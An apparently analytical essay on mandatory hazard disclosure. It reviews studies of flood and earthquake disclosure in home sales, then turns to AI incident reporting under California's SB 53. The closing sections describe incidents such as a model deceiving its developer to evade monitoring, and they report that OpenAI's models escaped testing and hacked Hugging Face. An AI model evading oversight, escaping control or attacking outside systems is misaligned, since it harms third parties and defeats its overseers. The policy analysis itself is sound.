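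An insurer can demand answers from a customer that needs its policy. AIUC requires customers to meet its safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. But most of these customers are likely to be smaller than the leading AI developers, and many use models they did not build and can't inspect.

Insurers have less power over the leading developers because they can offer only a small part of the cover those developers need. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a subsidiary, which would reduce outside insurers'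 influence. Insurers that exclude AI altogether have no need to ask developers for information.

A government backstop could help with the largest losses, but the flood programme shows the risk of designing one badly. A CSIS paper, sponsored by a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI verifiers, proposes that federal money pay only after insurers and the AI industry have paid a large share. This seems right to me, because companies that pass on the whole loss, as Write Your Own companies do, have little reason to pay for accurate information.

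Even an insurer that gets good information from a developer has no obvious reason to publish it. Publication would help rival insurers, and the developer would probably insist on secrecy. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurance did little to improve security. They want regulators to require standard AI incident data instead of waiting for insurers to produce it. CSIS also notes that cyber insurers never systematically pooled their incident data.

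*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that the leading developers jointly own an insurer that would set standards and review one another's incidents. Members would have a reason to be strict because they would pay for one another's accidents. (One co-author works at AIUC, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.) But developers could learn a great deal from these reviews without sharing any of it with the public.

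The anonymous database would make some information public, with the same limitation as FEMA's published flood claims. An insurer could use it to estimate how often AI systems fail in hospitals, for example, but a hospital choosing between two models would still not know which one had failed.

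## What mandatory disclosure did to house prices

Most studies of mandatory flood disclosure find that it lowers the price of risky homes by about 4%, compared with similar homes that the rule doesn't affect. Owners had feared such a fall, while supporters of disclosure had hoped for one because it would mean that buyers had stopped overpaying. But in Texas, where the sample is very large, the timing of the fall casts doubt on whether disclosure caused it. In South Carolina, home valuations rose after the state began asking sellers for more flood history.

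Comparing prices inside and outside a flood zone is a poor way to measure the effect of disclosure, because a house that floods may also have a river view that raises its price. *The impact of 2019 changes to Texas' flood disclosure requirements on house prices* (McClain and Mota, 2024) cites a review of such comparisons that found effects ranging from a 75.5% discount to a 61% premium for homes in the 100-year zone. Studies of disclosure therefore mostly use difference-in-differences, which compares how prices changed in the two areas when the rule took effect.

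Suppose similar houses inside and outside the flood zone all sell for $200,000. A year after the rule begins, those inside sell for $208,000 and those outside for $216,000. Prices rose 4% inside the zone and 8% outside it, so the method gives an effect of disclosure of about −4%. A "fall" in these studies can therefore mean a smaller rise. The method works only if prices in both areas would have changed by the same percentage without the rule.

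### North Carolina and California

In 1996 North Carolina began requiring sellers to tell buyers if they knew of a flood hazard or knew the house was in a federal flood plain. Pope (2008), in *Do Seller Disclosures Affect Property Values?*, found that prices in flood zones then fell by 4%. Before the rule, comparable homes inside and outside the zones had not differed substantially in price, according to Virginia Tech (2007), where Pope worked. The flood maps had been public all along, so buyers apparently hadn't looked at them, or had looked too late to bargain. Local estate agents said buyers usually received the new disclosure form on their first visit to a house.

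An early version of the analysis covered a single county and had only 178 sales in the 100-year zone, so a few unusual houses could have changed the result. Its data ended just before Hurricane Fran flooded the area in September 1996, so storm damage is an unlikely cause.

Pope found a similar effect from disclosing airport noise, even though buyers can hear the noise for themselves. Homes near Raleigh-Durham airport already sold for 4% less than comparable homes, and their prices dropped another 3% within a year of a rule that made sellers disclose the noise. Pope thought disclosure helped people choose homes that suited them, since some buyers don't mind planes or a flood zone, and he didn't take either result as an argument against it.

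In *Assessing the price effects of flood hazard disclosure*, Troy and Romm (2004) studied home sales across California before and after the state's 1998 Natural Hazard Disclosure Law. They found no significant price difference between flood-plain homes and comparable homes elsewhere before the law applied, but afterward the average flood-plain home sold for 4.2% less.

The effect was much larger in neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents. The law lowered the price of the average flood-plain home by $12,324 where half the residents were Hispanic, but by only $2,191 where 10% were. Troy and Romm suggest that federal flood rules had informed buyers less well in Hispanic communities. That is plausible, but they had data on each neighbourhood's residents and not on who bought each house, so we can't tell from their figures whether Hispanic buyers in particular changed what they paid. Some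 flood-plain sellers may also have had to disclose a fire or earthquake zone.

A single state's result could reflect something else that happened there that year. Lee (2021), in an early draft of *Adaptation to Natural Disasters by Better Information*, reduced that problem by using the different dates on which states adopted their disclosure forms. Lee also put the fall in prices at 4% in high-risk areas.

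Other research suggests that house prices don't fully reflect flood risk. The Press Herald, a newspaper in Maine, describes a paper in which Freddie Mac economists found no discount on Florida homes exposed to rising seas. The newspaper also cites an estimate that buyers overvalue flood-exposed homes by $121 billion to $237 billion in total. If flood-exposed homes are overvalued, a 4% fall after disclosure is at least partly a correction.

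### Why the Texas fall came 20 months late

Until September 2019, the Texas form covered past flooding, current flood insurance and the 100-year zone. The state then added the 500-year zone, asked for more detail about past claims and aid, and moved the flood questions into their own section. McClain and Mota, of Fannie Mae, studied about 2.2 million home sales from 2017 to 2022, of which roughly 133,000 were in 500-year zones and 85,000 in 100-year zones.

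Prices in 500-year zones fell 4.2% relative to homes with negligible flood risk. In 100-year zones, where sellers already had to disclose the zone, prices did not change significantly statewide. This is roughly what one would expect if the new form had caused the fall. E&E News reported that the law had "significantly decreased property prices", by about $15,000 for the most affected homes.

But prices fell most sharply in spring 2021, about 20 months after the law took effect. Prices in 100-year zones fell at around the same time, although sellers there had been disclosing the zone for years. By then, the listing site Realtor.com had added First Street's flood scores in August 2020, and its rival Redfin had rolled them out nationwide on January 3, 2021.

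McClain and Mota also tested false starting dates for the law. Any date before January 2021 also produced a price fall, though its size varied. The method evidently detected that prices were lower at the end of the period than at the beginning, which doesn't show that the law lowered them. Prices in 500-year zones had also been growing slightly more slowly before the law, so part of the gap might have opened without it.

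Prices could have been slow to respond because many buyers who closed in late 2019 had searched for a house under the old rules, and because agents might have needed to see some deals collapse before they lowered asking prices. McClain and Mota think these explanations are unlikely, partly because Texas already had a fairly good form. They also checked whether the pandemic caused the fall, but it affected the housing market mostly in mid-2020, which was too early.

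The study's most useful comparison covers only zip codes that Hurricane Harvey hit in 2017, where the data showed which homes had federal flood insurance at the time. It compares uninsured homes in the 500-year zone, whose sellers were least likely to have had anything to disclose before the law, with uninsured homes outside any flood zone. Prices of the 500-year homes fell by 1.9%, or about $7,700, and the fall began soon after the law and lasted. This is probably a better estimate than 4.2% of what the Texas form did by itself. It is still imperfect, because some uninsured homes may have flooded in Harvey, which their sellers already had to disclose, and because buyers in a recently flooded area may pay unusual attention to the form.

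### Putting the warning in the listing

Flanders, in northern Belgium, has required flood-risk labels in property listings since 2013, so buyers can see the warning before they visit a house. In *Housing market responses to mandatory flood risk disclosure*, Sun and Damen (2025) found that prices fell by up to 4.71% in zones of "potential" flood risk, though the typical effect was presumably smaller. They found no consistent effect in zones of "effective" flood risk, probably because buyers there already knew about the danger.

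The Texas results are similar. Prices changed little in the 100-year zone, where sellers had long had to disclose flood risk. The price effect may therefore depend on how much buyers learn from the label, in which case a very dangerous house could lose less value than a moderately risky one.

First Street's flood scores allow a more precise test. Listing sites call a score of 8 "severe" and a 9 "extreme". A house just above the line between them has almost the same modelled risk as a house just below it, but a worse label. *The Price and Distributional Impact of Flood Risk Disclosure* (Billings, Calder-Wang and Liu, 2026) compares such houses before and after the sites published the scores. Afterwards, the "extreme" houses sold for 3.3% less than the "severe" ones and took a week longer to sell. There had been no significant difference before the scores appeared, according to a summary of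 the paper. Near the coast the discount averaged 11%, while inland prices hardly responded.

The design is strong because it's hard to think of anything except the label that would change at exactly that score. But the 3.3% is only the price drop from being labeled "extreme" instead of "severe". The "severe" label may lower prices too, so the total effect of the scores could be larger. It is also a little worrying that the label affects prices when the risk is nearly the same. Buyers seem to respond more to the category than to the underlying estimate, and any system that sorts houses into categories will have this problem near its boundaries.

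Publication also changed who bought the riskiest homes. Buyers of "extreme" homes had incomes 5.3% lower, were older and more often used mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which many people with small deposits rely on. Billings and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lower prices. Poorer buyers minded floods no less than richer ones, but the discount mattered more to them.

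This complicates the fairness argument for disclosure. A family that gets 3.3% off a $350,000 house saves $11,550, which may be reasonable compensation for the risk. But if the house needs $60,000 of repairs, a family with few savings will have more trouble than a rich one. The discount helps only if the buyer can afford insurance or saves the money for a flood, and people who chose the house because it was cheap may not manage either.

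### Is a 4.2% discount too much?

A 4.2% discount on a $350,000 house is $14,700. One way to judge whether that is reasonable is to compare it with the flood damage that the buyer should expect. Suppose that each flood would cost the owner $100,000, that the yearly chance stays the same, and that the owner has no insurance, repairs the house after every flood and keeps it for 30 years. Future losses count for less than immediate ones, so assume a discount rate of 4% a year after inflation. With a yearly chance *p* and damage *D*, the present value of the expected losses is

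*p* × *D* × (1 − 1.04^−30) / 0.04, or about 17.29 × *p* × *D*.

| Yearly chance of flooding | Expected damage per year | Present value over 30 years | Price discount at 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $17,292 | $14,700 |
| 0.2% | $200 | $3,458 | $14,700 |

The discount is slightly smaller than the expected damage if the yearly chance of flooding is 1%, and more than four times as large if the chance is 0.2%. McClain and Mota measured the 4.2% discount in 500-year zones, where the mapped chance is between 0.2% and 1%. Under these assumptions, the discount would match the expected damage at a yearly chance of 0.85%, near the top of that range. Their narrower estimate of 1.9% would take $6,650 off the same house, which corresponds to a yearly chance of about 0.38% and is easier to reconcile with the map.

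The present values would halve if we assumed that a flood does $50,000 of damage instead of $100,000. Insurance premiums offer a check that doesn't require guessing the damage. Federal policies on Texas homes in 500-year zones cost an average of $552 a year between 2017 and 2021, and 30 years of such premiums have a present value of about $9,500. A buyer who got the full $14,700 discount could therefore have insured the house and kept about $5,000.

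The larger discount can still be rational. The federal policy pays at most $250,000 for the building and $100,000 for its contents, and it doesn't cover months of living somewhere else. Buyers may also suspect that the map understates the risk. A past flood is another reason to expect higher costs. The actuarial firm Milliman estimated that the buyer of a previously flooded home can face tens of thousands of dollars in flood damage over a mortgage, according to NRDC's *Undisclosed Flood Damage Financially Soaks Home Buyers*.

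The calculation also helps explain why agents were more willing than sellers to accept disclosure. The seller of this house loses $14,700, while an agent on a 3% commission loses $441, a small sum to give up to avoid a lawsuit.

### How disclosure can raise prices

Disclosure laws may raise house prices on average even if they lower the prices of risky homes. Nanda and Ross (2008), in *The Impact of Property Condition Disclosure Laws on Housing Prices*, followed 291 metropolitan areas, only some of them in states that adopted a general seller's disclosure form. They estimated from economic and institutional data how likely each area was to get such a law, and compared areas with similar likelihoods. Homes sold for about 3% to 4% more where the law required a form.

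These forms covered the whole condition of the house, and the study measured prices across entire metropolitan areas, so it doesn't show what happened in flood zones. States might also have adopted the laws when their housing markets were about to improve for reasons the data didn't capture. But there is a good theoretical reason to expect prices to rise, which the economist George Akerlof set out in 1970 using the example of defective used cars, or "lemons".

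Suppose a town has 100 similar houses, and ten have flooded. A buyer would pay $300,000 for a house known to have stayed dry and $250,000 for one known to have flooded. Without disclosure, buyers know that some houses have flooded but not which ones. The average house is worth $295,000, but buyers dislike the gamble and offer only $285,000. (Some owners of dry houses may refuse to sell at that price. This leaves a larger share of flooded houses on the market and pushes offers down further.)

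Now the town makes sellers disclose past floods, and buyers believe them. The dry houses sell for $300,000, up about 5%, and the flooded ones for $250,000, down about 12%. The average price rises 3.5%, from $285,000 to $295,000. A study of flooded houses would find that disclosure lowered prices, a study of the whole town would find that it raised them, and both would be right. A difference-in-differences study would find a gap of more than 12%, because it would count the gain on dry houses as part of the loss on flooded ones.

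This argument holds only if buyers already suspect that a house might flood. If they had never thought about floods, they would have paid $300,000 for every house, and disclosure would have lowered the average to $295,000 without helping the owners of dry houses. Buyers in North Carolina seem to have been closer to this unsuspecting kind, since they had been paying about the same inside and outside the flood zone. Buyers are probably more likely to suspect that an old house has a bad roof or faulty wiring, which the general forms also cover. So a general form could raise prices on average while its flood question lowered them in the flood zone.

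The Harvey data from Texas are weak evidence of the same effect. Homes in the 100-year zone that had insurance when the storm hit, but made no claim, gained 2.5% in price after the new form was introduced, relative to uninsured homes outside the flood zones. Those with a claim showed no significant change. McClain and Mota worry that a form with no past floods on it gives buyers a false sense of security. This is a reasonable worry, because a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding will usually have no past floods to report. Still, a house that stayed dry in Harvey while its neighbours flooded may stand on higher ground.

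### The South Carolina puzzle

When South Carolina introduced its stricter disclosure form, home valuations rose in the places where floods had done the most damage. *Disclosure Dilemmas*, a Federal Housing Finance Agency staff working paper by Doerner, Seiler and Suandi (2025), examined 84,474 home appraisals from January 2022 to mid-2024. An appraisal is a professional estimate of a house's value, which a lender uses to check that the house is good security for the loan.

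The earlier form already asked about the flood zone and federal flood claims. The new one also asked whether the owner had repaired flood damage without an insurance claim or had received federal disaster aid. Doerner and colleagues did not have the sellers' answers, so they divided the state into small census areas and called an area "high damage" if its federal flood claims exceeded $250,000. About 18,700 of the appraisals were in such areas, mostly around coastal towns such as Charleston and Myrtle Beach.

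After the state adopted the form, appraised values in the high-damage areas rose 1.6% relative to the rest of South Carolina. Appraisers know the agreed sale price before they start, and 89.2% of the appraisals matched or exceeded it. The ratio of appraisal to sale price did not change significantly after the reform, which suggests that buyers were agreeing to pay more and appraisers were accepting the higher prices.

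The appraisers did change how they reached their figures. They normally choose recent sales of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust those prices for differences from the house they are valuing. In high-damage areas after the reform, they chose slightly fewer comparables from flood zones, a drop of 0.9 percentage points. They also used 20% fewer negative words to describe problems with the site and made smaller adjustments. Doerner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that appraisers selected information that supported the higher prices.

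The drop in flood-zone comparables is small and only marginally significant. The paper's reported 247% reduction in the size of adjustments for the date of the comparable sale can't be literally true, because nothing can shrink by more than 100%. The number comes from a scale that works much like a logarithm, where a drop of 2.47 would normally mean a reduction of about 92%.

More experienced appraisers raised their valuations less. The busiest fifth raised theirs by 1.1%, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. The busiest appraisers also became 2.3 percentage points more likely to value a house below its agreed price, which they had previously done about 12% of the time. Experienced appraisers may know which streets flood, or may find it easier to give a lender an unwelcome valuation.

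Doerner and colleagues conclude that the new form modestly raised appraisals and changed how appraisers justified them. They suggest that buyers may have treated a clean flood history as good news, but they cannot say whether the houses that gained value were the ones with clean histories. They also note that most buyers read the form only after signing a contract, when they already want the purchase to go through. They call the result puzzling and ask for more research. The journal version, *When risk does not discount* (2026), makes a firmer claim, that fuller disclosure causes prices to rise in areas with a history of significant flooding.

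The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. The analysis dates the reform to the first quarter of 2023, when the state adopted the form, but the form took effect only on June 1. The data cover just one year before the reform. The high-damage areas are also mostly coastal, and their homes were already worth nearly 50% more, so growing demand for expensive coastal homes could have produced the same rise.

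Comparisons across the state border should help rule that out, and they don't show the rise. Doerner and colleagues compared Myrtle Beach with Wilmington, North Carolina, and found no significant effect of the reform on appraised values. A comparison of Hilton Head with Savannah, Georgia, showed a fall of about 4%, but the two markets had been moving differently before the reform, so that result is unreliable as well.

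*The Price of Transparency* (2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton, found no significant price change in South Carolina's high-risk areas overall, but 5.6% higher price growth in the most flood-exposed zip codes. The effects were strongest for coastal flooding. This supports the observation that prices rose in exposed places, but it covers the same reform in the same state and could have the same coastal explanation.

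The sellers' own answers would be a much better test. If the form raised prices by reassuring suspicious buyers, homes with no past floods should have gained value and homes with past floods should have lost it. If prices rose only because people wanted to live near the beach, both should have gained.

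## Whether disclosure changed where people live and what floods cost

The best evidence that warnings alone change little comes from earthquake disclosure. Since 1975 California has required estate agents to tell buyers if a house is close to an active fault. Palm (1981), in *Real Estate Agents and Special Studies Zones Disclosure*, surveyed people who had recently bought such houses and found that fewer than half knew about the fault zone. She concluded that the law had no measurable effect on buyers' behaviour or on house prices. Decades later, the economist Seunghoon Lee found that flood disclosure had kept people out of flood zones and made flood damage less common. Both studies have weaknesses, but they measured such different things that both could be largely right.

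### A warning that buyers forgot

The California law covered "special studies zones", strips of land within an eighth of a mile of an active fault. In 1979 Palm's team interviewed 207 people who had bought houses in these zones within the previous six months, in Berkeley and central Contra Costa County. Only 94 (45%) knew that their house was in a zone. Three buyers had tried to avoid the zones, and one had used the zone to bargain for a lower price. Of the 74 agents in the survey, 12 remembered a client who had backed out after hearing about the zone.

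Agents usually gave the warning late, about 91% of them when the buyer signed the purchase contract and only 9% while showing the house. By the time they signed, buyers had settled on the house and wanted to hear that they had chosen well. The wording on the standard form was that the property "is or may be situated in a Special Studies Zone", with no mention of earthquakes or faults. Listings in Berkeley used only the phrase "in Alquist-Priolo zone". Alquist and Priolo were the law's two sponsors, but a newcomer could have taken them for the local legislators.

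Some agents didn't understand the warning either. Nine of them, all in Contra Costa County, thought the zones concerned floods or transport surveys. Most of the others knew the zones concerned earthquakes but doubted people living there were in more danger than their neighbours. Some agents showed clients a coloured map of the zones, which could reassure them because it showed how many other houses were in the zones.

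To test whether a better warning would work, Palm wanted agents to give buyers either a one-page flyer or an illustrated brochure, at the first meeting, during a viewing or at the contract signing, and to compare the buyers' reactions. In Berkeley, 42 agents agreed to take part, but they reported only two sales. Few houses in the zones were selling, and the agents also "forgot" to hand out the material, probably because they were reluctant to use it. In Contra Costa County, none of the 13 agencies Palm approached agreed to take part. Yet nearly two thirds of the agents in her survey said they needed more and better information about the zones.

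Palm doubted that even a clear warning would have changed much. Buyers cared most about price and resale value, and ranked distance from a fault near the bottom of a list of 15 considerations. Many people believed that "all California is earthquake country", so moving a few streets away seemed pointless. Their reasoning was partly sound, because the zones covered only the risk of the ground breaking along a fault, which accounts for about 10% of potential earthquake damage. Most of the rest comes from shaking and unstable ground, which can be worse outside the zones.

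Palm also drew on a psychological model in which people must notice a warning, understand it, accept it, remember it and act on it. If 80% of the people who reach each of these five stages get through it, about a third (0.8^5) will act. If half do, about 3% will.

### What Palm's survey could have missed

The 45% average combines very different results from the two places. In Berkeley, 35 of 38 buyers knew about the zone, compared with 59 of 152 in Contra Costa County. Slow movement along the fault had visibly damaged walls and kerbs in Berkeley, which may have helped buyers there understand or remember the warning.

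Buyers who knew about the zone were also more likely to have earthquake insurance. Fourteen of the 87 who knew had it, compared with two of the 90 who did not. Disclosure may have led to this difference, but the buyers who knew were also better educated and may have been more cautious anyway.

The price evidence was mixed. In Contra Costa County, being in a zone was associated with a house price about $4,200 lower in 1977, but with no significant difference in 1972. Palm found no such discount in Berkeley or southern Alameda County, and suspected that something else about the Contra Costa neighbourhoods explained the discount there. Palm's *Public Response to Earthquake Hazard Information* (1981) also cites a Los Angeles County study in which the zones reduced home values by an average of $6,140.

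The survey's biggest gap is that it may miss the people most affected by a warning, because they may buy somewhere else. Palm therefore also interviewed 77 people who had bought near the zones but outside them. Of the 72 who said whether earthquake zones had affected their choice of house, 15 said they had. Palm saw no sign in this that buyers were avoiding the zones, because a similar share of buyers inside them said the same.

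But the answer can mean different things inside and outside the zones. Buyers inside had bought there anyway, while some of those outside may have stayed out because of the zones. If five of the 15 stayed out for that reason, they would be 7% of the nearby buyers, which is enough to matter but too few to detect reliably in such a small survey. They might also have heard about the zones from someone other than an agent, so the survey can't show what effect the law had.

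### How Lee measured flood damage

Lee had much more data and a better comparison. The 26 states adopted a form with a flood question between 1992 and 2003. When each state adopted it depended largely on court rulings about agents' liability, and Lee found little correlation between adoption dates and earlier flooding. This made it reasonable to compare states that already had the form with states that would adopt it later.

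Lee first needed a measure of floods that didn't depend on the damage they did. He used daily records from more than 3,000 river and coastal gauges to rate the water level or flow at each one on the same scale as the 100-year flood. He then estimated the largest flood in each community each year from its three nearest gauges.

Next he matched the floods with insurance adjusters' reports of damage to single-family houses. This gave him a damage curve, which shows how the chance that a community has any recorded damage rises with the size of the flood. He compared the curves for up to ten years before and after each group of states adopted the form, then subtracted the change over the same period in states that had not yet adopted it.

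In the states without the form, floods of a given size became more likely to cause damage over time. In the states with it, the curve hardly moved. The "reduction" is therefore mostly an increase that didn't happen. It was larger for bigger floods:

| Largest flood of the year | Chance of this in a given year | Reduction in the chance of any damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2- to 5-year | 30% | 3.5 percentage points |
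| 5- to 10-year | 10% | 4.2 points |
| 10- to 20-year | 5% | 7.6 points |
| 20- to 30-year | 1.7% | 8.2 points |
| 30- to 50-year | 1.3% | 11.9 points |

Lee combined these reductions into a yearly average of 2.7 percentage points, or 38% of the 7.1% baseline. The effect was nearly three times as large in communities with a lot of land in the flood zone as in those with little, as one would expect if the flood question caused it.

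The average should probably be a little lower. Lee gives a 30- to 50-year flood a yearly chance of 1 in 40, but that is the chance of a 40-year flood or anything larger. The chance that the year's largest flood falls between the two sizes is 1/30 − 1/50, or 1.3%. With the probabilities in the table, the average reduction is about 2.1 points. (The 38% has a different problem. Its baseline covers only years with at least a 2-year flood, while the reduction is averaged over all years, so a like-for-like percentage would be higher.)

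Statistical uncertainty matters more than either correction. The 95% confidence interval around the 2.7-point estimate runs from about 0.2 to 5.2 points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice that estimate. When Lee allowed for correlated errors among communities in the same state, the result was significant only at the 10% level.

The 38% also leaves out how much floods cost, because the study measures only whether a community had any damage and counts one wet house the same as 500. Among communities that did have damage, Lee found no clear overall change in the amount. In a 2021 draft, Lee had estimated that disclosure cut damage per person from small and moderate floods by at least 6%, which would save about $74 million a year nationwide, or 23 cents a person. Even that saving could be worthwhile, because sellers in an older study needed less than 40 minutes to fill in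 the form.

### People who never moved in

Lee attributes the lower damage to fewer people coming to live in flood zones. To test this, he used census blocks, the smallest areas for which the census publishes population counts, on either side of the flood-zone border. The risk may be similar on both sides, but the form treats them differently. Lee compared the population gap at the border before and after each state adopted the form, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between the two sides, such as the insurance requirement.

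After disclosure, the population of inhabited blocks in the flood zone fell 7% relative to blocks just outside it. The share of vacant homes in the zone rose from 9.5% to 10.9%. But the average number of people in a flood-zone block stayed about the same, so residents don't seem to have left. Lee concludes that some newcomers went elsewhere and that builders put up fewer houses in the zone than they otherwise would have. This makes sense, because buyers receive the form and existing owners learn nothing new from it.

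The 7% may overstate how many people avoided the zone. Suppose two neighbouring blocks would each have had 100 residents, but three people choose the dry block over the flood-prone one. The populations become 103 and 97, a gap of about 6%, although only 3% of the flood-prone block's residents went elsewhere. Lee checked for this by leaving out the blocks nearest the border and by using more distant blocks for comparison, and the effect did not shrink. He also compared whole communities and found that the population of high-risk ones fell by 1.7% relative to low-risk ones.

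A 7% fall in population is also too small to explain a 38% fall in the chance of damage. Suppose a random 7% of a town's houses had never been built. A flood that would have damaged only one house would then have a 7% chance of damaging none, and a flood that would have damaged several would be even less likely to miss them all. The chance of any damage should therefore fall by 7% at most. The people who stayed away may have avoided the most dangerous houses in particular, or buyers who read the form may have protected their homes better. If neither happened, the true reduction in damage is probably near the bottom of Lee's range.

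The damage records cover only insured houses, so if disclosure had led people to drop their insurance, recorded damage would have fallen even if just as many houses flooded. Lee found no drop in the number of policies in high-risk communities, which makes this explanation unlikely. He found no clear increase either, so buyers who responded to the form seem to have chosen a different house rather than bought insurance.

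Lee used the five states whose forms had no flood question as a check. If the forms worked by warning people about floods, these states should show no effect, and they showed no significant effect at the flood-zone border. The damage results are less reassuring, because the chance of damage in these states fell by 1.5 points for smaller floods and rose by 22 points for 30- to 50-year floods. Lee takes the rise as a sign of what happens when buyers aren't told about floods, but a form that doesn't mention floods shouldn't change the damage in either direction. With only five states, local accidents can strongly affect the results.

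### The Redfin experiment

The listing site Redfin avoided many of these problems by choosing at random which users saw flood-risk information. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) reports on this experiment, which covered 17.5 million users in late 2020. For each house they viewed, users in the treatment group saw a flood score from 1 to 10, produced by First Street, and the house's chance of flooding over 30 years. The score appeared about two thirds of the way down the page, and users couldn't filter their searches by it.

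The scores mattered mainly to people who had been looking at high-risk houses. After two months, the houses they viewed had 12% less flood risk than those viewed by similar users without the scores. The houses they made offers on had flood scores about 57% lower than those the comparison users made offers on. The 57% figure is probably less precise because offers are much rarer than page views.

People who had been looking at safer houses hardly changed their searches, and Redfin reports no significant change in the risk of the houses they bid on. The scores didn't change how likely users were to make an offer. Users who saw them kept looking for the same price, size and number of bedrooms, but accepted neighbourhoods that were less convenient for walking and cycling. They also made offers sooner. Fairweather and colleagues think the scores helped people rule out risky areas quickly.

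Random assignment makes this the best evidence that a warning can change which house someone chooses. But the trial's entry in a public registry, Metcalfe's *Expecting Climate Change* (2024), shows that the researchers registered it only in October 2024, more than three years after it ended, so readers can't check which comparisons they planned in advance. This matters most for results about particular groups, like the 57%. Fairweather is Redfin's chief economist, and one of her three coauthors used to work there and still does contract work for the company.

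The experiment can't show whether fewer people end up living in risky houses. If one buyer sees a score of 9 and decides against a house, another may buy it, perhaps a poorer family attracted by a lower price. The number of people at risk falls only if houses stay empty or builders stop adding new ones. Lee's census data suggest this happened over a longer period.

### Why Palm and Lee got different results

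Palm mostly measured whether people remembered and responded to a warning, while Lee measured where people lived and whether floods did damage. If 93 out of 100 buyers ignore a disclosure form and the other seven buy elsewhere, the form could still reduce a flood zone's population by 7%. So Palm may have been right about most buyers but missed an effect on the few who went elsewhere.

The wording probably mattered too. A yes to a question about flooding is easy to understand, but a buyer could have read California's fault form carefully without realizing it was about earthquakes.

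Timing is a less certain explanation for the difference. Some buyers got the flood form on their first visit, and others just before closing. In Palm's survey, buyers whose agents disclosed early were no more likely than other buyers to know about the zone, but this was a weak test because nearly all the agents followed the same routine.

Floods are also easier to avoid than earthquakes, because a house a few streets uphill may be much safer from flooding, while a large earthquake can shake a whole region. The Redfin results fit this explanation. The scores had a large effect in zip codes where flood risk varied a lot from house to house, and no effect where the risk was similar throughout the zip code.

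Borrowers in a flood zone also usually have to buy flood insurance, while California's lenders took almost no account of the fault zones. Lee's border comparison removes the effect that the insurance rule had before the form, but the form may have worked partly by alerting buyers to the cost of insurance sooner. If so, Lee's results don't show what disclosure would do without an insurance requirement. The Redfin experiment suggests that a warning can work without one, because the warnings mainly affected houses that First Street rated as high-risk and FEMA did not.

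Lee also had later data and a larger sample than Palm. Palm's price data ended in 1977, two years after disclosure began, and her survey took place two years later. Lee could use censuses taken up to 19 years after a state adopted its form. If 5% of an area's houses sell each year, at most a tenth will have sold under a new rule after two years, and at most half after ten. Lee had more than a million observations of census blocks, enough to detect a change of a few per cent that Palm's few hundred interviews could easily miss.

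### A rule that suited estate agents

Agents wanted legal protection in both cases, so that doesn't explain why the results differed. In Palm's survey, 96% of agents thought the law should require them to disclose the fault zones, and they valued the signed form as a defence against lawsuits. Agents campaigned for the seller's forms that Lee studied for the same reason, and those forms seem to have kept people out of flood zones even though that wasn't the agents' aim. So a rule that an industry wants for its own protection can still reduce harm to others.

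The industry can still weaken a disclosure rule by negotiating its details. California's real estate agents accepted fault disclosure in 1975 as part of a package that favoured property interests in other ways. The package exempted most new single-family wooden houses outside large developments from geological reports, and it changed the name "geologic hazard zones" to "special studies zones". State geologists also preferred the new name, because the old one could suggest that land outside the zones was safe, but the new name didn't sound like a warning to buyers.

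## What AI developers must report after an incident, and how companies shaped the rules

California's SB 53 requires leading AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but most of the events it covers count only if someone is hurt. Legislators narrowed a broader July 2025 draft that September to satisfy its opponents, all of them business and trade groups. A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed, after its own models had escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

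### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any of these events is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.)
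2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft with no meaningful human oversight. On the natural reading, a rogue cyberattack that costs its victims $900 million and injures nobody is not a critical safety incident. (The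 second clause leaves some room to argue that the risk has to be that large but the harm does not.)

Only the fourth clause covers a near miss, and it requires deception. It wouldn't cover a model that reaches a forbidden network without deceiving anyone, for example because an engineer left a connection open.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short, plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend it later.

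The 15 days run from discovery, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The actual-knowledge standard in house sales creates a similar problem. SB 53 partly deals with this by requiring large developers (those with revenue above $500 million a year) to publish how they identify incidents and then follow their own procedures. But finding incidents takes effort. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

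The public doesn't see the reports. Developers and members of the public file them through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. A company choosing between two AI coding agents will not be able to tell from the summary whether either was involved in an incident.

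A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the category. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them.

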